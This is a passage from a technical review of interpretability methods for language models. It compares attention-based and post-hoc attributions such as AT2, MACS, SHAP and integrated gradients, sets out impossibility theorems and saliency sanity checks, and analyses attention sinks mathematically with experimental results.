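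AT2 shows that attention weights contain information about what a model uses, because a fixed set of coefficients applied to those weights can predict the effects of deletion on new texts. The earlier failures of average attention on the Phi models must therefore be due at least partly to how people combined the heads.

The information in attention weights becomes usable only through deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a source's influence as the effect of removing it, fit AT2's coefficients to that effect, and then use the same effect to score the method. AT2 is therefore an attention-based predictor of a post-hoc measurement, and it shares any flaws that deletion has as a measure of influence. Its success does not justify reading a heat map from an arbitrary head, or an average over heads, as an explanation.

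The comparison with gradients is also uneven, because AT2 was trained to predict the effects of deletions and the gradient method was not. A fairer comparison would use a learned combination of gradients, or of attention scores that include the value vectors. Either might match or outperform AT2, in which case AT2's advantage would be due to its training rather than to attention in particular.

A high coefficient also does not prove that the output depends on that head. A head can attend to the right sentence without contributing to the answer, and its weights would still help predict which deletions affect the answer.

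AT2 has limits even as a predictor. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that it adds up the sources' scores and so misses interactions between them. They also note that the model uses attention for all the words it might produce next. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the weights cannot show which evidence supports the word it chose.

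AT2 answers Bastings and Filippova's objection that one could simply use the trusted measure instead, because deletion takes far more computation for each response. That advantage could shrink if leave-one-out becomes faster. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists ways to speed it up, such as reusing stored calculations or running the deletions on a substitute model. It also studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a guarantee that holds if the model is sufficiently stable.

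### Corrections without training, and chains of reasoning

A score that works without being fitted to deletions would be better evidence for attention itself. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed one called MACS in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. For each input token, MACS takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives the token, then multiplies these maxima across the layers. A token scores highly only if some head attends to it strongly in layer after layer. Before multiplying, MACS replaces each maximum $m$ with $0.8m + 0.2$ so that a single low value doesn't bring a token's score close to zero.

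Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. They measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. They also removed tokens in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and compared how much each order damaged the output. Higher is better on both measures. The last two columns come from a separate test on news summaries, where the model alone produced 7.5 tokens per second and used 16.1 GB of memory.

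| Method | Ranking of the answer's tokens | Difference between removal orders | Tokens per second | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 3.0 | 42.6 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 3.5 | 24.1 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 5.7 | 18.0 |

MACS performs about as well as AttnLRP on the removal test, although it uses only attention weights and needs no backward pass. Rollout uses the same weights but ranks the answer's tokens little better than chance, so much depends on how the weights are combined. The ranking test inflates every method's score because it counts only the generation step at which the method ranked the answer best, and a user who doesn't know the answer could not pick that step. A method can also score well on it by highlighting the answer, whether or not the model relied on it.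 The removal test is stronger evidence, but it covers only one model and one kind of question, and average attention also looked good until researchers tried a second model.

Most of these methods link a generated statement directly to the prompt. But when a model reasons in steps, its answer may depend mainly on an earlier step, which depends on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect links with a method called CAGE. It applies any existing attribution method to each generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Then it multiplies the scores along every path back to the prompt, much as rollout does across layers. If an answer draws 0.8 of its score from an earlier step and 0.2 from prompt sentence B, and that step draws entirely on prompt sentence A,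 then A receives 0.8 and B receives 0.2, whereas a direct attribution would credit only B.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They deleted prompt sentences in order from highest to lowest score and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability, where a smaller area is better. CAGE improved every method in these tests. On multi-step reasoning questions, it lowered the area for Llama 3 8B from 0.474 to 0.412 with integrated gradients, and from 0.341 to 0.307 with a method that deletes sentences one at a time.

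One of the five methods multiplied integrated gradients by attention weights, which hardly helped. With CAGE, its area was 0.418, slightly worse than integrated gradients alone. On a task where Qwen 3 8B had to repeat facts from the prompt, its area was 0.232, against 0.202 for integrated gradients alone. The test used an unweighted sum of attention over all heads and layers. AT2 was designed to replace this kind of sum with learned coefficients, which might have helped more.

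## The case that post-hoc methods are unreliable too

Bastings and Filippova advise using a post-hoc method instead of attention weights, but this helps only if the post-hoc scores are more faithful. Some researchers argue that the switch only replaces one set of errors with another. The strongest evidence for this view concerns SHAP and integrated gradients, the two methods best known for their mathematical guarantees.

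### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose a model rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor wants to know whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. Both are asking how the output would change if one feature changed somewhat and the others stayed the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions can answer such questions.

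Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output at the baseline. For SHAP, the baseline is usually the training data, so the average output over that data replaces the output at a single baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

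A model with one feature shows the problem. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(3x,\ 2-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $\max(x,\ 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

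The first two models have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the feature. The third responds like the first, but its attribution is zero. A positive score therefore does not mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because adding the same function of the other features to each model leaves these attributions unchanged. The plain gradient distinguishes the first two models, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other.

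Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour while the feature's attribution equals that number. This holds for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, including ordinary neural networks. The proof assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline extends beyond the range counted as near the input.

They state the consequence in terms of a test. A user looks only at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

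$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss, which ignores the model altogether, already reaches 1.

This result shows that the scores cannot be used to infer how the model behaves on nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) misdescribes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

### How often the inference fails in practice

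Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, because a theorem about the least favourable model might matter little if such models were rare. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the actual slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could predict the change. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images,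 where each pixel counted as a feature, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

None of the datasets was text, where people usually want to know how the prediction would change if a word were removed. That is a much larger change than a 10% shift in a feature. In a model that only adds up its features, SHAP and integrated gradients answer this question exactly, because each score is the effect of moving that feature from the baseline to its actual value. This no longer holds when words interact. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to use these scores to infer how small changes in a feature affect the prediction, but a weaker reason not to use them to estimate the effect of removing a word.

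People draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task first and then run the model on inputs chosen for that task. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, for example, a user can try $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the current one and look for a change in output larger than $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, this test raises no false alarms and detects a real response with a probability of at least

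$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $L = 1$, a feature may change by 5%, and the threshold is an output change of 1%, five runs of the model give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

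For a narrow question, querying the model directly therefore works better than a heat map of the whole document. Leave-one-out queries the model directly, but it tests only deletion, which can create unnatural inputs. A user who cares about a different change, such as replacing one name with another, can make that change and observe the output without computing any attribution.

### Eight methods as approximations of one model

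Post-hoc methods also contradict one another, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why. They proved that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing, which is to fit a simple model $g$, in practice a linear one, to the complex model $f$ around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input. Its distribution defines the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs on which $g$ should imitate $f$. The loss $\ell$ measures how poorly $g$ imitates $f$ there. Some methods require $g$ to match the output of $f$, and others its slope.

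| Method | Neighbourhood | What the simple model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slope |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous inputs) | The input plus random noise | Output |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slope |
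| LIME | Copies with features missing, weighted by closeness | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Copies with features missing, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Leave-one-out | Copies that isolate one feature at a time | Output |

For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is 2, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, the average slope between 0 and 1. If $x$ rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21, which is close to the 0.20 that a slope of 2 predicts and about twice the 0.10 that a slope of 1 predicts. If $x$ falls to 0, the output falls by 1, exactly as a slope of 1 predicts, while a slope of 2 predicts a fall of 2. Both values are correct, but they differ because the gradient describes small changes around $x = 1$ and integrated gradients describes the whole change between the baseline and $x = 1$.

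Han and colleagues generalise this in their "no free lunch" theorem. If the simple model cannot reproduce the complex one everywhere, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood around it, so the failure may lie far from any input the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that scores from complete and linear methods can mislead even about how the complex model behaves immediately around the input being explained.

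This account also weakens Jain and Wallace's argument based on the low agreement between attention and post-hoc scores, because even post-hoc methods can disagree with each other when they use different neighbourhoods.

### Maps that survived random weights

In an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over an image, depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

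Maps of the plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any training.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But randomization scrambled the signs, and the rank correlation soon fell to zero when signs were included. Both methods multiply by the input, which can leave the picture visible in the map regardless of what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that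 an analyst who judges by eye could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images partly explained the result. If a picture contains only a single digit, any reasonable map will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks in which the correct map was known, such as pairs of photographs where only one photograph determined the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, the guided backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map of a random network covered both. They argue that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and that researchers should compare methods on particular tasks. They do not conclude that guided backpropagation is sound in general.

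Later work also narrowed the original finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images. For every method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation, the explanations changed when the model's weights were randomized. The test therefore counts mainly against methods like guided backpropagation. Han and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation does not approximate the model locally.

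### Favoured positions and favoured tokens

For text, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for methods that favour certain positions or tokens regardless of the content. They built random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, to predict the labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance, so no position or token should regularly have been ranked most important.

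Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six methods scored highest, over 1,000 test sequences and ten training runs per model. They measured bias as the distance between the resulting distribution and an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. The table gives position bias on the sequences of full stops and commas, and token bias on sequences of varied punctuation marks.

| Method | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Token bias, BERT | Token bias, ModernBERT |
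|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The gradient was the most biased method in all four columns. In ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than the older BERT but more token bias.

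A method that disagreed with the others was also more likely to be biased. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the other methods' also had the largest position bias. The same was true of preferred tokens and token bias in four of the six.

Kamp and colleagues then trained both models to recognise statements about causes, which they did almost perfectly. Each text consisted of three sentences, and the tests included all six orders of those sentences, so a method without position bias should have picked its top token from each position equally often. With BERT, the top token was slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For texts with causal statements, integrated gradients was the most biased method on BERT, and partition SHAP was the most biased on ModernBERT. Users therefore can't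 avoid the problem by permanently ruling out one method.

All six methods explained the same networks, so the differences between their explanations must come at least partly from the methods. Some of the bias may still accurately reflect the networks. The gradient measures sensitivity, and a network could be more sensitive to its first input position even when it has learned nothing useful. In that case, the mistake would be to treat sensitivity as importance. Kamp and colleagues describe bias as a joint product of the method, the model and the random seed, and caution against generalising from six methods and a few artificial datasets.

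The seed matters in other fields too. *Signal or noise?* compares networks trained from different seeds on the same data to classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The maps may still be faithful, because two accurate networks may rely on different parts of a recording. *The Attribution Impossibility* makes a similar point about features that carry nearly the same information, and attributes the disagreement to explaining a single model, not to SHAP.

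Deliberate deception is a further risk, since people can make both attention-based and post-hoc explanations hide a feature that a model uses.

### One method for one question

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that a method can be valid for one stated question even if it fails on others. In the framework of Han and colleagues, the user specifies a neighbourhood and a loss, and the best explanation is by definition the one that fits them. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, provided the model has a well-defined gradient. Defenders of attention argued similarly when they limited their claim to where information travelled.

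This reply refutes the idea that disagreement between methods discredits all of them. But it requires users to know which question each method answers, and they often receive a heat map without being told. The best linear fit can also be poor. In "not good", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other, which a separate score for each word cannot express. When the question is about a moderate change, as in the loan example, Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance which method will work without detailed knowledge of the model.

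### Training a model so that its attributions are faithful

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed changing the model instead of the explanation method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how to train a language model so that its attributions meet two conditions for faithfulness. The first is agreement with the measured effects of interventions, such as masking a token. The second is validity, which requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. An ordinary language model has not been trained to treat an all-zero embedding as missing information, so its response to one may be poor evidence of how the replaced word affected its output.

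*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier, smaller version of the idea. The method fine-tunes RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on texts with masked tokens, so that masking no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can then use masking to measure how faithful an explanation is. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets tested.

Guide Labs used masking to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Training replaces random tokens with a mask, and the model learns to restore them. The mask therefore comes to represent missing information at a position, and Guide Labs uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

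Steerling-8B also passes each prediction through a layer of concepts. More than 33,000 of them have labels that people can read, and about three times as many have none. Because the final step is linear, the score of each output token is an exact sum:

$$\ell = \text{labelled concepts} + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

Agreement therefore holds exactly for changes to the concepts' contributions in this sum.

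The model performed respectably for the amount of computation used to train it. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B. The models it was compared with used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In experiments with smaller models, the concept layer only slightly changed how performance improved with computation, and four measures of interpretability improved as computation grew.

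Those measures are less conclusive than the scaling trend suggests. In the final model, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the terms in the sum above. But this figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could understand. A language model rated how well the labelled concepts matched the words they promote, and its average score was 3.77 out of 5.

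All four measures concern concepts. None tests whether the scores for input tokens predict the effect of masking those tokens, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, integrated gradients passes through blends of the mask and the actual token, but training presents each position as one or the other, so most points on the path are still unfamiliar to the model. Second, some words are redundant. In the review where either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for a negative verdict, integrated gradients gives each word half the credit if the model treats them alike. The scores then predict that masking one word will remove half the effect, but the verdict will not change.

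A user of Steerling-8B can find the effect of masking one token by masking it and running the model again. The result meets both conditions for that intervention, and requires one extra forward pass per token. People who have to explain a model already in use have this option only if its training included masking.

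## What the rest of the network does with an attended token

An attended token's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, its value vector and the later layers. Critics and defenders of attention-based explanations disagree about how much a reader misses by looking only at the weights, and one can calculate this for a small enough network.

### A classifier small enough to solve

Lopardo and colleagues analyse a classifier that labels a text positive when its output is above zero. It has a single layer of $K$ attention heads, and only the query of the special classification token matters. Each head multiplies its average of the value vectors by its own part $W_\ell$ of a final linear layer, and the network averages the results. For one head, the output is

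$$f = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t, \qquad c_t = W_\ell v_t$$

The number $c_t$ is what the head would output if token $t$ received all the attention. A heat map of the weights shows $\alpha_t$ but not $c_t$.

To find the gradient, consider what happens when the embedding $e_t$ of one token moves slightly. The token's value vector changes, and so does its key, which changes the attention weights. Under the softmax, a small rise in the token's score raises its own weight at the rate $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_s$ at the rate $\alpha_s\alpha_t$. Together these shifts move the head's average by $\alpha_t(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s)$. With $d$ for the key length, the full gradient is

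$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\alpha_t\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q\right]$$

where every quantity in the brackets except $d$ belongs to head $i$. The first term is the effect through the token's content: the weight, multiplied by the matrix $W_v$ that makes value vectors and by the output layer. The second is the effect through attention. Its middle factor equals $c_t$ minus the head's current output, so drawing more attention to a token raises the output only if the token would, on its own, give a higher output than the whole text does.

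If a token's value vector is close to the average, the second term is negligible. In a model with one head, the gradient is then $\alpha_t$ times the same vector for every token, so its length ranks such tokens as attention does. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that the factor $\alpha_t$ partly explains the correlations that Jain and Wallace measured between attention and gradients. The sign of a token's score still comes from $W_v$ and $W_\ell$, so a token with a large attention weight can have a negative score.

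The value vector becomes more visible in gradient times input. Multiplying the one-head gradient by the embedding gives

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t c_t + \alpha_t s_t\,(c_t - f)$$

where $s_t$ is the token's attention score before the softmax. The first part is simply the token's term in the sum that makes up the output.

The second theorem of Lopardo and colleagues concerns LIME, which here replaces random words with a placeholder token and fits a linear model to the results. For a long document, the coefficient of word $j$ is approximately

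$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t\,:\,\text{word } j} W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big)$$

Here $v_{h,t}$ is the placeholder's value vector at position $t$, and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the weight this position would receive if placeholders replaced the whole text. The coefficient therefore compares what the word adds to the output with what a placeholder would add in its place.

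LIME recovers each word's term if no token dominates the scores, because the network pads each text with filler tokens to a fixed length (256 in the experiments). With so many tokens, replacing a few words hardly changes the denominator of the softmax. Each word's term therefore stays about the same whichever other words are present, and the network behaves almost like a linear model.

By the same reasoning, the constant should be 1, not 3/2, because a linear model fitted to a sum of separate terms returns those terms unchanged. The proof arrives at 3/2 because it treats every number of removed words as equally likely even after assuming that word $j$ survived, although a word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few words. The constant is the same for all words, so correcting it changes neither their ranking nor their signs.

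Both formulas contain the value vector and the output layer. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the token's own content adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight. LIME's coefficient is also close to zero when the placeholder contributes as much as the word it replaces, so the choice of placeholder affects the explanation.

These results cover one attention layer that feeds a linear output, without feed-forward networks or skip (residual) connections. Lopardo and colleagues think skip connections would be easy to add, because they are linear, but that approximation errors could grow from layer to layer in a deeper model. The LIME formula also requires a long document in a much longer window, with no repeated words, but in practice it fitted reviews of a few dozen tokens that did repeat words.

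In a classifier with six layers of six heads, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average first-layer attention was −0.42 for one negative review. It rose to 0.67 when the coefficients were replaced by their absolute values. In that review, attention partly indicated which words mattered, but not which way they pushed the prediction. A single review cannot show how often this happens.

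The LIME formula also assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so that every weight becomes small in a long text. This assumption matters for real language models because when one token receives most of the attention, removing it changes all the other weights considerably.

### Three tokens and three rankings

Suppose a head attends to tokens A, B and C with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Fully attended, they would give outputs of 0, −2 and +1. The actual output is

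$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.5$$

If an analyst deletes A and rescales the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did, B and C have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to −1.25.

| Token | Attention weight | Output if fully attended | Weight times contribution | Output without the token | Effect of the token's presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | +0.75 |
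| B | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | +0.14 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.67 | +0.17 |

Attention ranks A first, weight times contribution ranks it last, and deletion ranks it first again. The agreement between attention and deletion is partly a coincidence, because A matters to the deletion test for a reason that the weight alone does not reveal. A contributes nothing itself, but it takes up 60% of the average and so dilutes B and C. In general, the effect of a token's presence is

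$$\frac{\alpha_t\,(c_t - f)}{1 - \alpha_t}$$

The difference $c_t - f$ also appears in the gradient formula, where it measures the effect of increasing the attention on a token. A token with a contribution of zero can therefore have a large effect if the output without it would be far from zero.

All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The weights show how the head divided its average among the tokens. Weight times contribution shows how much of the output came from each token's own content, and these scores add up to −0.5. Deletion shows how the output would have differed if the token had been absent. A user who cares only about the verdict would instead ask which deletion changes the sign of the output. Only deleting B does, although deleting A changes the output by more.

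Two of these answers come from procedures that are both called ablation. Setting a token's value vector to zero while keeping all the attention weights fixed gives effects of 0, −0.6 and +0.1. Removing the token and letting the softmax redistribute its weight gives +0.75, −0.64 and +0.17. A report that a token "was ablated" is incomplete unless the analyst specifies which procedure they used.

### Sinks as a way to do nothing

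Token A resembles an attention sink such as BERT's separator. In many newer language models, the sink is the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token has the largest weight in 98% of attention heads.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first position receives 56% of the attention on average in the small version of GPT-2. They measured attention from the second half of each input in layers 4 to 11, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens each from ordinary sentences, mathematical problems and computer code. Erasing the first word's embedding left the figure at 56%, but giving the first position the position code of the second cut it to 2%, so the model attends to the position rather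 than the word in it.

The first position is special because text generators use a mask that prevents attention to later tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every other token averages over those before it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink in Llama-2-7B to this difference. Averaging makes the vectors of later tokens less variable but doesn't affect the first token's, and a few units in the next feed-forward network then amplify the difference. When they stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a sink too. Sinks may form differently in different models. Ran-Milo and colleagues identified three components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but for each one, there are other models that lack it and still have sinks.

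Like BERT's separator, the sinks in newer models have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the median in the same head. The sink's keys are also short, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), but they produce high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

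If the sink's value vector is exactly zero and its weight is $\alpha_0$, the head's output is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t = (1-\alpha_0)\sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_0}\, v_t$$

The sum on the right is the average the head would compute without the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor in front of this sum as an implicit gate. In the three-token example, the average without A is −1.25, and the gate of 0.4 scales it to −0.5. If A had a weight of 0.98 and the other two tokens kept their relative weights, the output would be −0.025.

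The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add cannot lower them all. It can instead put almost all the weight on a token with a tiny value vector. Its output is then close to zero, and the residual connection carries the existing representation forward nearly unchanged.

A result from Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a sink $s$ has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Then

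$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.02V$, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most about $0.07V$. A head that concentrates its attention on one token can therefore produce a near-zero output only if that token's value vector is short. An analyst can measure this length, but the heat map does not show it.

### A task that requires a sink

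*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for one type of task, so a better training procedure would not avoid them there. Each sequence in the task begins with a fixed start token, and one later token is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position it must output zero.

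The theorem for a single softmax layer states that a model with a small enough worst-case error must, with high probability, place nearly all its attention on the start token at every position after it except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some ordinary position the model gives a fixed share of its weight to a token with content.
2. The output there must be almost zero whatever the content is. The contributions of several tokens might cancel out, but the same must hold for very short sequences, which leave hardly anything to cancel with. The value matrix must therefore turn much of the possible content into nearly zero.
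3. At the trigger, the model uses the same value matrix to output the average of that content. If two different contents have both become nearly zero, the model cannot produce the two different averages that the task requires.

The start token has no content that the model uses later, so the model can give it a value vector of zero without losing useful information. For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has an attention sink at some ordinary position.

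Normalisation makes the sink necessary. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. This model solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token. Small trained models showed the same pattern, developing sinks with softmax but not with ReLU attention.

The task is artificial, but some heads in real models appear to work like this. Ran-Milo cites Barbero and colleagues (2025), who studied a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and attends to the first token in encyclopedia text. The theorem does not show that every sink in a large model has this function, and some clearly do more.

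### Sinks that contribute something

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, shrank the short value vector of the first token, an attention sink, towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The further they shrank it, the worse the model predicted text. This suggests that the sink does more than absorb spare attention, since otherwise it could lose its value vector without harm.

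They explain the damage by the direction of the vector. To measure direction as well as length, they define a token's contribution weight as its share of the layer's output $o$:

$$c_t = \alpha_t \cdot \frac{\lVert v_t \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix, and $c_t$ no longer refers to the final output. The first two factors resemble the length-based correction of Kobayashi and colleagues. The cosine adds a sign, which is negative when a token's contribution points against the direction of the output. The contribution weights of all tokens and heads sum to one.

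The value vectors of ordinary tokens tended to point in slightly similar directions, with cosines of about 0.2, while the sink's value vector pointed slightly against them, at about −0.2. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the sink points against the other tokens in all five of their models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up to an unwanted push in the tokens' common direction, which the sink cancels. In line with this, a head's output was smallest when the sink's attention weight was clearly below one, whereas a sink with a value vector of zero would shrink the output most at a weight of one.

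They also measured how well the attention weight alone accounts for differences in contribution within a single layer. The $R^2$ (1 for a perfect account, 0 for none) was 0.08 for the first token, the sink, and 0.45 for all other tokens. The weight is therefore almost worthless as a guide to the sink's contribution and a mediocre guide to the rest. Multiplying the weight by the cosine raised the figure for the other tokens to 0.83.

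Contribution weights also did better than attention weights and length-based scores when Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from the inputs of four language models in order of importance. Their main comparison left the sinks in place, because deleting them does enough damage to hide the other differences. The contribution weight measures only what a token contributes to the output of one layer. It does not show whether later layers use that output, or for which of the model's possible answers.

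In image models, sinks can have a second function. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the model DINOv2, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so heads that attended to them did almost nothing. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every patch, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

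They confirmed the difference by intervening on each type of sink. For do-nothing sinks, setting the value vector to zero changed the model's final representations very little, while blocking attention to the sink changed them much more. Similarly, in the three-token example, A's content contributes nothing, but removing A increases the contribution of the other tokens. For broadcasting sinks, both interventions changed the representations substantially. Replacing the sink's value vector with the sink's value vector from another picture changed them much less, so what these heads broadcast seems to depend little on the picture.

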